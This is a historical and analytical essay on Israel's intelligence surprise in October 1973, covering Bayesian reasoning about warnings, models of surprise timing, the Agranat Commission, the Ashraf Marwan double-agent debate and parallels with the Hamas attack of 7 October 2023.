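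These calculations assume that the report of the evacuation is true. Zlotnick thought suspect evidence was perhaps the hardest problem, because an analyst's trust in a report depends partly on whether he already believes what it implies. In his example, an analyst doubts Cuban refugees' sightings of missiles because he thinks Moscow would not do anything so foolish. Even moderate doubt makes a report much weaker evidence. If there is one chance in ten that the source would have sent the report regardless of the facts, the ratio falls from 50 to about 8. At one chance in two, it falls to about 2, and even the first analyst ends up below the threshold. An analyst who distrusts a report only because he thinks war unlikely has counted his starting probability twice.

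### Counting past exercises

A simpler method is to count how many deployments have led to an attack. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied a rule for such records. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the estimated chance that it will happen next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 harmless deployments, the chance that the next one is an attack is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. This is just under the example's threshold, so the reservists would stay at home.

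Laplace derived the rule for trials that all have the same unknown chance of success, where any chance is equally plausible beforehand. It is a sensible way to estimate how likely a new machine is to break down. But the president decides whether a deployment becomes a war, and he can look at the same record as the analyst.

Suppose that Egypt plans 20 harmless exercises and then an attack. The estimate falls from one in three after the first exercise to one in twelve after the tenth and one in twenty-two after the twentieth, when the next deployment is certain to be the attack. An opponent who knew the rule and the threshold could choose in advance when to attack. The estimate first drops below the 5 per cent threshold after 19 harmless exercises, so he could attack on the twentieth deployment.

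A better approach is to compare two explanations for the 20 harmless exercises. Egypt may only be training, or it may also be preparing Israel to ignore the twenty-first deployment. Both predict the 20 harmless exercises equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An analyst who gave the second explanation a 10 per cent chance at the start should still give it 10 per cent after five or ten years of watching these exercises.

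Real analysts, however, don't know which exercise the opponent has picked for the attack. If each of the first 40 was equally likely to be picked, the chance that the twenty-first is the attack is only about 0.3 per cent, well below Laplace's figure. Counting past exercises can therefore overstate the risk as well as understate it. The analyst's estimate comes to depend on the number of exercises, which the opponent controls, when it should depend on what the opponent would gain by attacking now.

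### Axelrod's model of surprise

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asks when to use a means of surprise, such as a double agent, a cracked code, a new weapon or a sudden change in standard operating procedures. Using it usually risks exposing it, so the owner may do better to save it for something more important. Egypt's means of surprise in 1973 was Israel's habit of treating deployments at the canal as exercises.

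Axelrod shows that in a model of this kind the best policy is a threshold, where the owner waits until the stakes are high enough and then acts. He illustrates this with a dice game in which waiting costs money, so some waiting improves the player's average result but too much worsens it. On average, a player who stops at the first roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or higher wins $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3. These values fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player collects $3 for every spot on the die when he stops.

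Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, later adapted and extended the model for attacks on computer systems. They use these quantities:

- s is what is at stake now, and T is the lowest stake at which the owner will act.
- G(T) is his average gain when he does act.
- S, or Stealth, is the chance that the resource will still work next time if he uses it now.
- P, or Persistence, is the chance that it will still work next time if he does not.
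- w is the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period.

The value of the resource is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

The condition for waiting follows from their definitions. If the owner acts now, he gets s plus whatever the resource is still worth afterwards, which is wSV. If he waits, he has wPV. He should therefore wait as long as

s < w × (P − S) × V

Waiting to use a resource is worthwhile when the resource lasts if unused, when using it destroys it, and when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest.

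An opponent's habit of ignoring exercises could fit this description closely. Suppose, for illustration, that the habit always survives harmless exercises (P = 1) and never survives an attack (S = 0), and that w is 0.9. A die roll sets the stakes in each period. In one version the stakes equal the number rolled, and in the other they double with each higher number. The table gives the value of the habit under each policy.

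| Attack on a roll of at least | Stakes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 10.50 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 12.16 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 14.29 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 16.97 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 20.00 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 21.33 |

The owner does best to attack on a five or a six when the stakes are even, but to wait for a six when they are doubling, which means letting the opportunity pass in five periods out of six. Until the attack, the observer sees exactly what he would see from an army that never meant to attack.

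The record of harmless exercises therefore comes only from occasions when an attack was not worth making. Axelrod concludes that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. He also argues that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise. The reason is that an observer who sees more routine behaviour has more of it to rely on.

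The model fits 1973 imperfectly. Axelrod treats the stakes as independent of the owner's choices. That was partly true of Sadat's domestic and diplomatic troubles, but he also created the occasion himself by deciding on war. Repeating the exercises also added little burden, because they trained his army anyway.

The model is also hard to test. Axelrod and Iliev apply their version to four cases, but only after the event. They explain Iran's hasty attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco by high stakes. For Chinese espionage at a time of low stakes, they suggest that China expected its methods to go out of date soon or its targets not to notice. With that much freedom to choose explanations, few cases could count against the model. It is more useful as a warning about how to interpret an uneventful record.

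### Experiments on false alarms

The calculations so far do not depend on boredom or fatigue. Even a perfect reasoner, human or machine, would lower its estimate of the risk of attack after repeated exercises. Real people may discount warnings further than the evidence justifies.

In reports for the US Army Research Institute in 1973 and 1974, the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments on how people react to a threat after an earlier, similar one has been cancelled. He varied how probable the threat was and how late the cancellation came. His 1984 book *Cry Wolf* calls the loss of response after a cancelled threat the false alarm effect, which he judged relatively strong and reliable.

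Research on weather and other hazards is more mixed. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), which cites Breznitz, reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn that supports this. But *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk* found survey evidence against this cry-wolf effect, and its respondents strongly wanted weather warnings. People may not respond to a real warning the way their survey answers suggest, so this evidence weakens the case for the effect but does not refute it.

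It would be rash to apply these results directly to AMAN, because most concern members of the public who receive warnings from an authority, whereas AMAN's officers were professionals who issued them. A closer comparison is with the ministers, who had heard warnings of an Egyptian attack in December 1972 and again in the spring of 1973. Unlike people in a tornado zone, the ministers also faced an enemy that could wait to attack until they had stopped heeding warnings.

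### The CIA's trials after the war

Would analysts have done better if they had written down their probabilities and combined them using Bayes' rule? Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how the CIA's Office of Political Research tried this on Arab-Israeli hostilities from autumn 1974 to June 1976. The office ran similar series on a North Vietnamese offensive and on war between China and the Soviet Union.

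Each analyst began by dividing 100 per cent among four possibilities for the next 30 days. Syria might plan to attack Israel, Israel might plan to attack an Arab state, Egypt might plan to disavow its disengagement agreement, or none of these would happen. Most analysts gave the last between 70 and 95 per cent, which left at least a 5 per cent chance of one of the other three, far higher than "lower than low".

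For each report period, the analysts submitted items of evidence, and a coordinator sent the combined list back to all of them. Each analyst, working alone, judged how likely every item was under each possibility, and the formula was used to update the probabilities from these judgements. In Schweitzer's worked example, an Israeli minister calls the economic situation one of "war and scarcity". An analyst thinks this statement 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning to attack Syria and 80 per cent likely if it is not, so the probability of an attack rises from 10 to 12 per cent.

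The method had two advantages. Analysts had to ask how well each item of evidence fitted the possibilities they did not believe in, which AMAN's research branch seldom did. Readers could also see how far the analysts disagreed. In October 1973, Israel's leaders might have learned from this that some AMAN officers, such as Yaari, were far more worried than the official estimate suggested.

The trials, however, were a weak test of forecasting. Schweitzer says they successfully predicted "non-events", since no hostilities were forecast and none occurred. Someone who answered "no war" every month would have done as well, and Zeira had the same kind of success in May 1973. Zlotnick had foreseen this problem. Next week's situation is usually much like today's, so a method can be right many times before anyone learns whether it can detect a surprise.

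Another weakness was that the reports were at least three days old when readers got them. Schweitzer considered the procedure too cumbersome for a crisis. A report that included the Soviet evacuation of 4 October would have arrived after the war began.

The formula can also produce a near-certainty that even strong evidence later barely changes. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 per cent probability of war and sees twenty reassuring items, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.8. Each item lowers his estimate only slightly, but all twenty lower it to 0.06 per cent. If he sees an item that he gave zero chance of appearing before a war, his probability of war becomes zero and no later evidence can raise it. Schweitzer's group replaced zeros with very small numbers. It also dropped old evidence and recalculated from starting probabilities that the analysts updated from time to time. Dropping old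 evidence in this way matters a great deal if an opponent is supplying the reassurance.

### What the arithmetic can explain about AMAN

One could object that the calculations explain nothing about 1973, because AMAN's officers used words rather than numbers. *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995) describes leaders who argued about Arab intentions and capabilities without likelihood ratios. In late September, Dayan came to see a limited Syrian attack as an immediate danger, while Zeira still expected military weakness to restrain the Arabs.

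The objection is right about how these men thought, but Bayes' rule still applies because it is a standard for judging what the evidence justified, whether or not anyone did the calculation. An officer who says that war is very unlikely, and says the same after the Soviet families leave, has in effect either treated the evacuation as weak evidence or started with a probability very close to zero, and it is fair to ask him which. Dayan and Zeira seem to have differed because they had different starting probabilities, though the rule cannot prove this.

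With these invented numbers, the exercises and the Concept together would have been enough to keep Israel from mobilizing once the Soviet families left, but neither would have been enough alone. If Egypt had rarely exercised, so that a deployment had a ratio of 20, the analyst who starts at 0.01 per cent would have raised his estimate to only 0.2 per cent after the deployment and kept the reservists at home. The evacuation would then have raised it to about 9 per cent, and he would have mobilized. With frequent exercises, he reaches only 1 per cent after both events. An analyst without the Concept, who starts at 1 per cent, reaches 50 per cent despite the exercises.

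## How much of the surprise was Egypt's and Syria's doing

Egypt worked hard to deceive Israel, but AMAN might have missed the attack even without the deception. To judge how much the deception contributed to the surprise, a historian would have to establish whether the Egyptians knew about the Concept, whether they designed their deception around it, and whether the attack would have surprised Israel anyway.

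Israel has released many minutes, testimonies and telegrams, while Egypt's archives remain largely closed. Historians can therefore trace Israeli mistakes almost hour by hour, but they know Egyptian plans mainly from memoirs. This imbalance alone would make the surprise look like Israel's own doing, even if it was not.

### The Agranat Commission's verdict

The Agranat Commission's partial report of April 1974 gave three causes for the failure. AMAN's leaders had clung to the Concept after it stopped being true. Their director had promised the army a warning without good reason to think he could deliver it. And in the last days before the war, AMAN had plenty of warning intelligence but explained it away, taking the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. Egypt's deception appears in this account only at the end, as something competent officers should have seen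 through.

The commission blamed military officers. It recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Shalev from their posts, moving Bendman and Gedaliah out of intelligence roles, and suspending Gonen, who had commanded the southern front. It did not fault Dayan, because his military advisers had not recommended stronger precautions than the ones he took, and it praised Meir's decisions on the morning of 6 October.

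The reasoning about Dayan is weak, because he could get a national estimate only from AMAN. Yigael Yadin, a member of the Agranat Commission in 1974, knew this because he had helped lead the 1963 inquiry that recommended a counterweight to AMAN.

Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, has little respect for the commission. Its terms of reference covered only the run-up to the war and the first three days of fighting, and it paid little attention to Meir's diplomacy. Some members admitted years later that they had thought it crucial to stabilise her government. Hours before Yadin agreed to serve, he asked her confidants whether she would make him a minister. These facts don't show that the commission was wrong about AMAN, but they are a good reason not to take its silence about the ministers as evidence that they were blameless.

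### The case against Zeira

Uri Bar-Joseph goes further than the commission and holds Zeira personally responsible for much of the failure. He and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski argued in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003) that Zeira and Bendman had an unusually strong need for closure, meaning they wanted firm answers and disliked open questions. Bar-Joseph's most damaging evidence is that Zeira kept the special means switched off for most of the week while his superiors believed they were on.

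If Bar-Joseph is right, Egypt's deception fooled few of the people who mattered. Most of AMAN's senior analysts of Egypt and Syria already expected war, so a more open-minded director with the same reports might well have told Elazar to mobilize.

Zeira's character can explain only part of the surprise. The research branch held the Concept before he became director, and Shalev and Bendman defended it alongside him. The special means might have picked up nothing even if he had used them. Dayan and Elazar had also seen much of the evidence, including the tank counts on the Golan and the news of the Soviet evacuation, and neither pressed to call up the reserves before the last morning. Zeira probably deprived Israel of a day or more of warning, but he was not solely responsible for the government's belief that Egypt would stay on its side of the canal, since most of its members already thought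 so.

### What Dayan told the defence establishment in July

Zaki Shalom makes this last point in INSS's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, which analyses a speech Dayan gave to senior defence staff at the Habima Theatre in Tel Aviv on 17 July 1973. Dayan thought the Arab states would not launch a planned, total war in the foreseeable future, and said that if they did, he would make another speech to explain why. Although he was defence minister, he spent most of his time on politics.

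Dayan began with the meeting of President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in June. Neither power wanted a war, he said, and so "the Arabs are justly disappointed, and we are rightly satisfied". He described the Arab states as badly led and divided. Syria, Iraq and Jordan no longer formed a common front, and the Palestinian organisations were in conflict with Jordan. He called Sadat "a very weak leader" and said his people were tired and apathetic after so many promises. Dayan discussed the military balance only near the end. He said the enemy had about three times Israel's numbers, but Israel had the better army and the better lines, and the Arabs more or less knew they would lose.

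Egypt's deception planners were responsible for little of this. The improvement in relations between Washington and Moscow was real, and so were Jordan's quarrels with its neighbours. The low opinion of Sadat was older than any version of the deception plan. In October 1970, within days of Nasser's death, Zeira's predecessor Aharon Yariv called Sadat "a colorless person" and told a parliamentary committee that there were many jokes about him. In January 1971 military intelligence sent Sadat's handwriting to a graphologist, who reported that he was stubborn but did not stick to his goals.

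The same facts could have supported the opposite forecast, because an agreement between the great powers to leave the Middle East as it was would have given Sadat more reason to fight. At a general staff meeting in April, an officer who was probably Zeira himself said that if the Egyptians decided on war, they would go ahead even if the Russians told them not to. That September, at a conference of non-aligned states, Sadat publicly warned the great powers that no understanding between them could hold against the wishes of smaller countries.

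A single speech is weak evidence of what a whole government believed, and Dayan gave this one three months before an election. According to Gelber, the government had recently directed the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, so Dayan was either less sure than he sounded or no longer took that directive seriously. But Shalom also quotes Meir and Zeira making similar arguments in private, so the speech is hard to dismiss as electioneering.

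Yigal Kipnis, whom INSS quotes, makes the more radical claim that Israel had secretly promised not to strike first, and not to raise tension if Egypt called up its reserves on a large scale, in return for American delay over a settlement. On this view, Meir and Dayan held back Israel's reserves partly to keep that promise. Shalom thinks it possible that Israel promised not to strike first. The claim about the reserves is harder to accept, because Elazar did not ask for a general call-up until the morning of 6 October, and Meir agreed in little over an hour.

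### Oren's objection to the Concept as an explanation

Oren argues that it is a mistake to call the Concept faulty. Egypt's precondition for war came from Egyptian sources, so the Israelis only had to compare it with the weapons Egypt received. AMAN debated whether Egypt's Scuds had arrived and who controlled them, and reached the wrong answer. It also failed to consider that Egypt's president might be desperate enough to fight before his arsenal was ready. Oren regards these as ordinary errors in using the kind of working assumption that every government needs.

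He also describes the Concept differently from the commission. In his version, Egypt wanted a weapon that could reach Israeli cities so that each side would spare the other's interior and the fighting, already expected to be a limited campaign, would stay in Sinai. If he is right, AMAN erred less in assuming that Egypt would fight for all of Sinai than in what it assumed about the Scuds. But Egypt attacked while Israel's best source was reporting that the Scuds were not yet operational, so AMAN would still have been relying on a condition that Sadat had dropped.

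According to Oren, the most damaging belief was that the regular army alone could stop an attack on both fronts. He argues that about 36 hours before the war, Israel's leaders set aside AMAN's estimate and began to act on the suspicion that war might come. They still didn't call up the reserves, because they expected the regulars to hold. The same confidence made Meir unwilling to bargain. In March 1973 the most she would offer Nixon was to move Israeli troops a few dozen kilometres back from the canal, while Sadat wanted a guarantee of eventual full withdrawal.

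Oren's argument explains the early defeats better than it explains the surprise. Overconfidence in the regulars is why a late warning did so much harm. But the commanders' behaviour on 6 October suggests that the estimate had also held them back from calling up the reserves. Elazar wanted a large call-up as soon as he believed war was coming, so he did not think the regulars were enough. Dayan wanted a much smaller one even then, which fits Oren's argument much better.

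### Was Marwan working for Egypt?

Zeira's own explanation shifts much of the blame to the Mossad. Smith recounts in *Uri Bar-Joseph on the Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel* that Zeira's 1993 memoirs gave many details about the source who had warned the Mossad before the war. Zeira claimed that the source was a double agent, someone who pretends to spy for one side while serving the other.

The historian Ahron Bregman publicly identified him as Marwan in 2002, and later wrote in The Jewish Chronicle that this was the stupidest thing he had ever done. In 2007 Marwan's body was found in the garden below his London flat. The police investigated for three years but could not establish whether he had jumped or been pushed. Zamir accused Zeira of leaking the name. According to The Forward's *Double Agent Drama Could Lead to Charges*, the two men kept accusing each other until the case reached Israel's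 attorney general.

The argument intensified again in September 2025, when the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published an investigation based on four years of work and previously unpublished intelligence files. Bergman and Robovitch, in *ملاك الخداع* ("Angel of Deception"), conclude that Marwan worked for Egypt throughout. Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report* summarises their finding that he was "the spearhead of a sophisticated Egyptian deception operation".

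Their most important evidence concerns late August 1973. Sadat and Assad met on 26 and 27 August. According to Ynet, Marwan took part in the meetings, starting late that month, at which the two presidents decided how to fight the war and chose 6 October as the date. But he told the Mossad that they had postponed the war, that the preparations would not be complete before the end of the year, and that Sadat would probably not attack at all. The Mossad circulated these reports widely, including to Meir and Dayan.

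Bergman and Robovitch also point out that from the start of 1973 Marwan had repeatedly warned that war was close, sometimes with an exact date, and no war came. They consider his final warning too vague and too late to be useful. They find his first offers suspicious, because no agent in the Mossad's history had promised so much information on so many subjects. They quote Shlomo Gazit, who rebuilt AMAN after the war and whose remarks they published only after his death. He believed that Marwan had manipulated Zamir at will and was "the central cog in Egypt's deception plan".

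The Saudi newspaper Okaz goes further, concluding from the documents that Marwan's reassurance led Israel to cancel its alert and return to routine in August and September. But the army had returned to its normal state of alert before the two presidents met. Marwan's report may have kept Israel relaxed, but it cannot have caused the army to lower its alert.

### The replies

The Mossad called the findings "baseless and a distortion of historical reality". In 2023 it had published a book of records from the war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ashraf Marwan... The Man of a Single Story* reports that the book included a document in which the agency refused to regard Marwan as a double agent. The Mossad maintains that joint checks by Israel's intelligence bodies cleared him. Egypt Today's *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was ‘spearhead of Egyptian deception’* (2025) notes that the Mossad's director, David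 Barnea, called him a "fantastic agent" at a ceremony for the war's fiftieth anniversary.

Bar-Joseph argues in *A Question of Loyalty*, and later in *The Angel*, that the information Marwan delivered was too valuable for him to have been a double agent. Services that run double agents usually build trust by letting them pass on true information of little value. Marwan handed over the Egyptian army's order of battle, its war plans and the signs that would precede an attack, which could have led Egypt to lose the war. Bar-Joseph attributes the late warning to Marwan being abroad when Sadat issued the order to attack, and says he contacted the Mossad once he realised what was happening.

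In a 2022 interview cited in *Ashraf Marwan* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Major General Mohammed Rashad also said that Marwan was a genuine Israeli spy, with motives that were "basically financial". Rashad headed the Israeli department of Egypt's military intelligence from 1966 to 1978.

Nearly everyone else in the dispute has a stake in whether Marwan was a double agent. If he was, he fooled the Mossad, and AMAN's officers, Zeira and Gazit among them, look better. The Mossad has good reason to defend the best source it ever had. Marwan was Nasser's son-in-law, and Egypt would rather he had been a hero than a traitor. President Hosni Mubarak vouched for his patriotism in 2007 and denied that he had told Israel the date of the war. But Zamir's telegram shows that Marwan did give the date, so Mubarak was either misinformed or covering up an embarrassment. Rashad had nothing obvious to gain by his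 statement, which makes it more believable. Still, Egypt had secret services other than military intelligence, and one of them could have run Marwan without telling Rashad.

The table sets out how each side can explain the main facts.

| What Marwan did | If Egypt controlled him | If he really spied for Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over plans and high-level documents from 1970 on | Expensive bait | What Israel was paying for |
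| Reported at the end of 1972 that Egypt was leaning toward war without the missing weapons | Hard to explain, because it undermined the Concept | An accurate report |
| Raised alarms in late 1972 and spring 1973 | Conditioning | Plans that Sadat dropped, or poor information |
| Reported in late August that there would be no war before the end of the year | A lie at the decisive moment | He did not know the date, or he kept it back |
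| Warned on the night of 5 October | A way of keeping Israel's trust when it was too late to matter | A warning sent once he was sure |
| Suggested that Israel publish the attack plan | Hard to explain, because Sadat might have had to call off the attack | An attempt to stop the war |

The false alarms do little to settle the matter, since a loyal spy at Sadat's side would have reported each of Sadat's changes of mind and a planted one would have invented some. The August report is much better evidence, provided that Marwan was in the room when the presidents chose the date. But according to Zamir's telegram, Marwan said that Sadat had told nobody. Oren writes that the two general staffs ratified a tentative plan only on 3 October, so even if Marwan had heard the date in August, he might not have thought it firm. An Egyptian or Syrian record of who attended and what they heard would be the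 best test, but historians do not have one.

The warning of 5 October is the strongest evidence on the other side. It let Israel begin mobilizing several hours before the attack, and Elazar wanted to use those hours to bomb Syria. Sadat's son Gamal has argued that Marwan timed the warning to leave Israel too little time to call up its reserves, but silence would have left it none. If Egypt had planned the warning, it would have been taking an enormous risk with its own operation and Syria's to protect the reputation of an agent whose most important job was nearly over.

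Marwan probably did spy for Israel, but it is less clear that he told Israel everything he knew. A man who sold secrets for money and enjoyed his position in Cairo might have kept back the one secret so closely held that a leak would be traced straight to him. This guess would explain both the excellent documents he supplied and his bad report in August, but nobody has produced proof.

### If Egypt supplied the Concept

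If Bergman and Robovitch are right that Marwan was under Egyptian control, Egypt's role was much larger than most histories allow. The most authoritative statement of what Egypt needed before going to war reached Israel through him. Egypt would therefore have supplied the assumption AMAN used to interpret the Egyptian army's behavior, as well as the exercises and newspaper stories that AMAN misread. In the usual account, AMAN formed that assumption itself, and Egypt then supplied evidence that fitted it.

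That would have made the error very difficult to find. An analyst who doubts what he sees at the canal can compare it with what he knows of the enemy's thinking. If the enemy also supplied that knowledge, the two will agree and he will become more confident. AMAN's habit of checking Egypt's arsenal for strike aircraft would have been such a comparison, because Egypt would have told it what to look for. Egypt could also have learned from the Mossad's questions to Marwan what Israel was worried about and what it had failed to notice.

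But Egypt's commanders really had wanted long-range weapons, so Egypt probably did not make the model up, and the documents on the precondition were probably genuine, whoever Marwan was working for. An Egyptian deception would have meant giving Israel a true account and then letting it go out of date.

Marwan's report of late 1972 is evidence against the double-agent theory, because it said that Egypt might fight without the weapons. If his controllers wanted Israel to rely on the old precondition, they would have had reason to stop him from sending it. Whichever side he served, AMAN made a mistake by holding to the precondition after the man who had reported it corrected it.

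### What Egypt knew about the Concept

The Egyptians certainly knew the precondition, because it had been their own, but historians cannot show that they knew how heavily AMAN relied on it. Egyptians who studied Israeli press interviews would have found a general confidence that Egypt was too weak to attack. They would not necessarily have learned that one branch of AMAN was judging the likelihood of war by whether Egypt had strike aircraft.

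Egyptian accounts claim a lot of credit for the deception, but they fit this more limited knowledge. The military historian Abdo Mubasher, in Sada El-Balad's *عبده مباشر*, describes three levels of secrecy. Egypt wanted to hide whether it had decided on war, the time and direction of the attack, and what weapons it had and whether they were new. Any army preparing an attack would want to hide these things, whatever its enemy believed about bombers.

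Egypt's handling of its long-range weapons also suggests that it did not know the Concept in detail. If Sadat had known which weapons AMAN was counting, he would have had good reason to keep new strike aircraft and missiles out of Egypt, or at least out of sight, until the war was over. But the Libyan and Iraqi jets arrived in the spring and the Scuds in August. Egypt was lucky that AMAN judged the aircraft too few and the missiles not yet ready. If Marwan was a double agent, however, Egypt very probably did know the Concept in detail.

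### What the deception was built around

Egypt's planners aimed at broader beliefs that they could be fairly sure Israel held. Sada El-Balad's *الخداع الاستراتيجي.. السلاح الذي استخدمه السادات قبل ساعة الصفر* describes bad news about the economy, repeated statements that there would be no military solution, and a cycle of call-ups and releases. In July 1972 Egypt discharged about 30,000 conscripts who had served since 1967. Many of them had been working in the rear, so the army got a reassuring headline while losing little fighting strength. On another occasion Egypt put its air bases on alert, Israel raised its own readiness in response, and Egypt then announced that the alert had been a routine drill.

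None of these measures refers to the Concept's precondition. All of them would have made sense against an enemy who merely thought Egypt was poor, tired and badly armed, which is close to what Dayan told his audience in July. Stories about worn-out equipment did support the Concept, since an army short of spare parts was clearly not about to acquire a strategic air force, but they also supported every other reason for thinking Egypt would not fight.

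The scenario of the Tahrir 41 exercise, in which Egypt conquered the whole of Sinai, is the part of the deception most likely to have been made to fit the Concept. But the staff officers who wrote it may simply have borrowed from Egypt's existing plan for a deep advance. So the evidence supports a deception that fitted the Concept, but does not show that Egypt designed it to fit.

### Whether Israel would have missed the attack anyway

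Shalev spent many years on this problem after the war and wrote a book about it, *Israel's Intelligence Assessment before the Yom Kippur War: Disentangling Deception and Distraction*. As the former head of research, he had a stake in the answer, because any error that Egypt had planted was one fewer for his own branch to admit. Separating those errors from the branch's own is still worth attempting, and the Golan offers something close to a comparison.

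The Syrians concealed far less than the Egyptians did, yet AMAN still attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of an Israeli strike. Syrian deception contributed very little to that explanation. This suggests that AMAN's leaders could find a harmless reason for almost any deployment, and that without an exercise on the canal they might have said Egypt was afraid too. They did say so on 5 October, when the exercise could no longer explain the evidence.

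The comparison is imperfect because AMAN's forecast for Syria rested on its forecast for Egypt. Every officer whom the Tahrir 41 exercise reassured about the canal also had reason to worry less about the Golan, so Egypt's deception protected both armies. Without the exercise, AMAN would have had to explain why nearly the whole Egyptian army was massing at the canal with no public reason. Zeira might have found an explanation, but Elazar had wanted to prepare in December and again in April on weaker evidence, and it is much harder to believe that he would have waited until the last morning.

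Egypt's deception had to make up for its military weakness, hence the title of the Israeli historian Yigal Sheffy's study, *Overcoming Strategic Weakness*. Egypt needed Israel to put off mobilizing until Egyptian infantry were across the canal. A few days of doubt were enough for that, so Egypt didn't have to convince Israel that war was impossible. Even if the deception had failed and Israel had mobilized in time, Oren points out, Sadat could have called off the attack, mocked the Israelis for panicking and tried again later.

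Israel would probably have underestimated the danger of war in 1973 whatever Egypt did, because most of the reasons for its confidence came from within Israel. The deception probably mattered most in the last week before the war, when it gave Zeira and Shalev a plausible explanation each time someone asked about Egyptian activity at the canal. Calling up the reserves two days earlier would have given Israel enough time to mobilize them, but we can only guess whether it would have done so without the deception.

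## Israel's reforms after 1973 and the attack of 7 October 2023

After the Yom Kippur War, Israel tried to ensure that its leaders would never again have to rely on a single unchallenged estimate. Fifty years and a day after that war began, Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed the Gaza Strip, broke through the border fence on a Jewish holiday and surprised Israel again. According to Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, about 5,000 attackers crossed the border and killed more than 1,160 people in a day. The army's own inquiries, which Zitun summarises, judged the surprise worse than that of 1973.

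### The remedies

To end AMAN's monopoly, the Agranat Commission recommended that the Mossad and the foreign ministry do more research of their own. Ministers would then find out when the agencies disagreed. Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* that after the war the agencies competed to challenge each other's assumptions. He suspects that they often did so to get politicians' attention, but he thinks the competition made their assessments livelier.

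Little of this competition extended to Gaza. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the American Institute for Defense Analyses, found that the Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had produced little analysis of emerging threats from Gaza. Ministers would therefore have had trouble getting a second opinion about Hamas in 2023.

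AMAN also set up a small control department, usually called the devil's advocate unit, to argue against its own research branch. Because the head of research had been able to reprimand Yaari in 1973 for passing on a warning, the colonel who runs the unit reports to the director of AMAN instead. As Bar describes the method, analysts propose a hypothesis, even a far-fetched one, and work out what signs they would see if it were true. An officer using it in 1973 could have hypothesized that Sadat wanted only a strip of the canal bank, then checked whether Egypt's missiles covered that strip.

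The unit's head said in 2008 that its contrary view had seldom turned out to be right. One exception was Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000, when the official estimate predicted heavy fighting and the unit correctly expected the militia Hezbollah to keep things mostly quiet. A low success rate is to be expected of a unit that must oppose estimates that are usually correct, but it makes the unit easy to ignore.

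Structured methods of analysis address a different fault, AMAN's failure to examine the premise behind its rule about strike aircraft. In a key assumptions check, analysts list everything an estimate depends on and ask what would make each item false. In an analysis of competing hypotheses, they test each piece of evidence against several explanations, much as CIA analysts did in the trials of 1974 to 1976. A red team is ordered to attack the prevailing view.

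Accounts differ on how much AMAN used these methods. Hanauer and Connell found that it failed to apply them to Hamas, leaving dissenters outside any formal process. But Ynet, comparing the two surprises in September 2026, wrote that Israeli intelligence had used red teams and competing hypotheses for years without preventing the failure. Perhaps AMAN knew the methods well but rarely applied them to its beliefs about Hamas.

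### The belief that Hamas was deterred

Israel's leaders believed that Hamas did not want a large war. According to Shapira, they thought Hamas had learned from Israel's past military operations, above all the one in May 2021, that war would do it too much harm, and that a new barrier had made raids into Israel hardly worth attempting. Israel also let Qatari money into Gaza and gave thousands of Gazans permits to work in Israel, believing that Hamas now had something to lose.

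Hanauer and Connell quote Herzi Halevi, later chief of staff, telling a planning meeting in December 2021 that Hamas had gone "in the direction of an arrangement and calm". Ten days before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu discussed protests in Gaza with the defence minister and the heads of the army, the Shin Bet and the National Security Council. The meeting included several agencies, as the reformers of 1974 would have wanted, but everyone there agreed that Hamas did not want escalation.

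AMAN had taken the Concept's precondition from Egyptian sources. The belief about Hamas came more from Israelis imagining what they would want in Hamas's position, which Ynetnews calls projecting Israeli logic onto Hamas. In 1973 AMAN prepared for a war over the whole of Sinai and failed to foresee a limited one. In 2023 the army made the opposite error, expecting a limited raid rather than an invasion. According to Zitun, Southern Command's worst case was about 70 attackers crossing at two places.

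The army also assumed that Hamas would not go to war without Israel noticing first. This assumption resembled the promise of advance warning that the army had relied on in 1973, and it had a similar effect on where the army placed its troops. Confident in the barrier, commanders thinned out the troops behind it. Hanauer and Connell count 35 battalions in the West Bank on the day of the attack and three on the Gaza border.

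### The plan called Jericho Wall

AMAN obtained an early outline of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and a detailed version in May 2022, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, which takes its title from the army's code name for the plan. The later version was about 40 pages long. Hanauer and Connell write that it called for an attack on a sabbath or Jewish holiday, with drones disabling the border cameras before fighters stormed villages and bases. Hamas followed the plan almost exactly on 7 October.

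Some officers took the plan seriously at first. In July 2022 the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, briefed senior commanders on "The Mass Invasion Plan of Hamas" and called it the gravest threat the army faced in defending the country. That month Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but Zitun reports that nothing came of the order.

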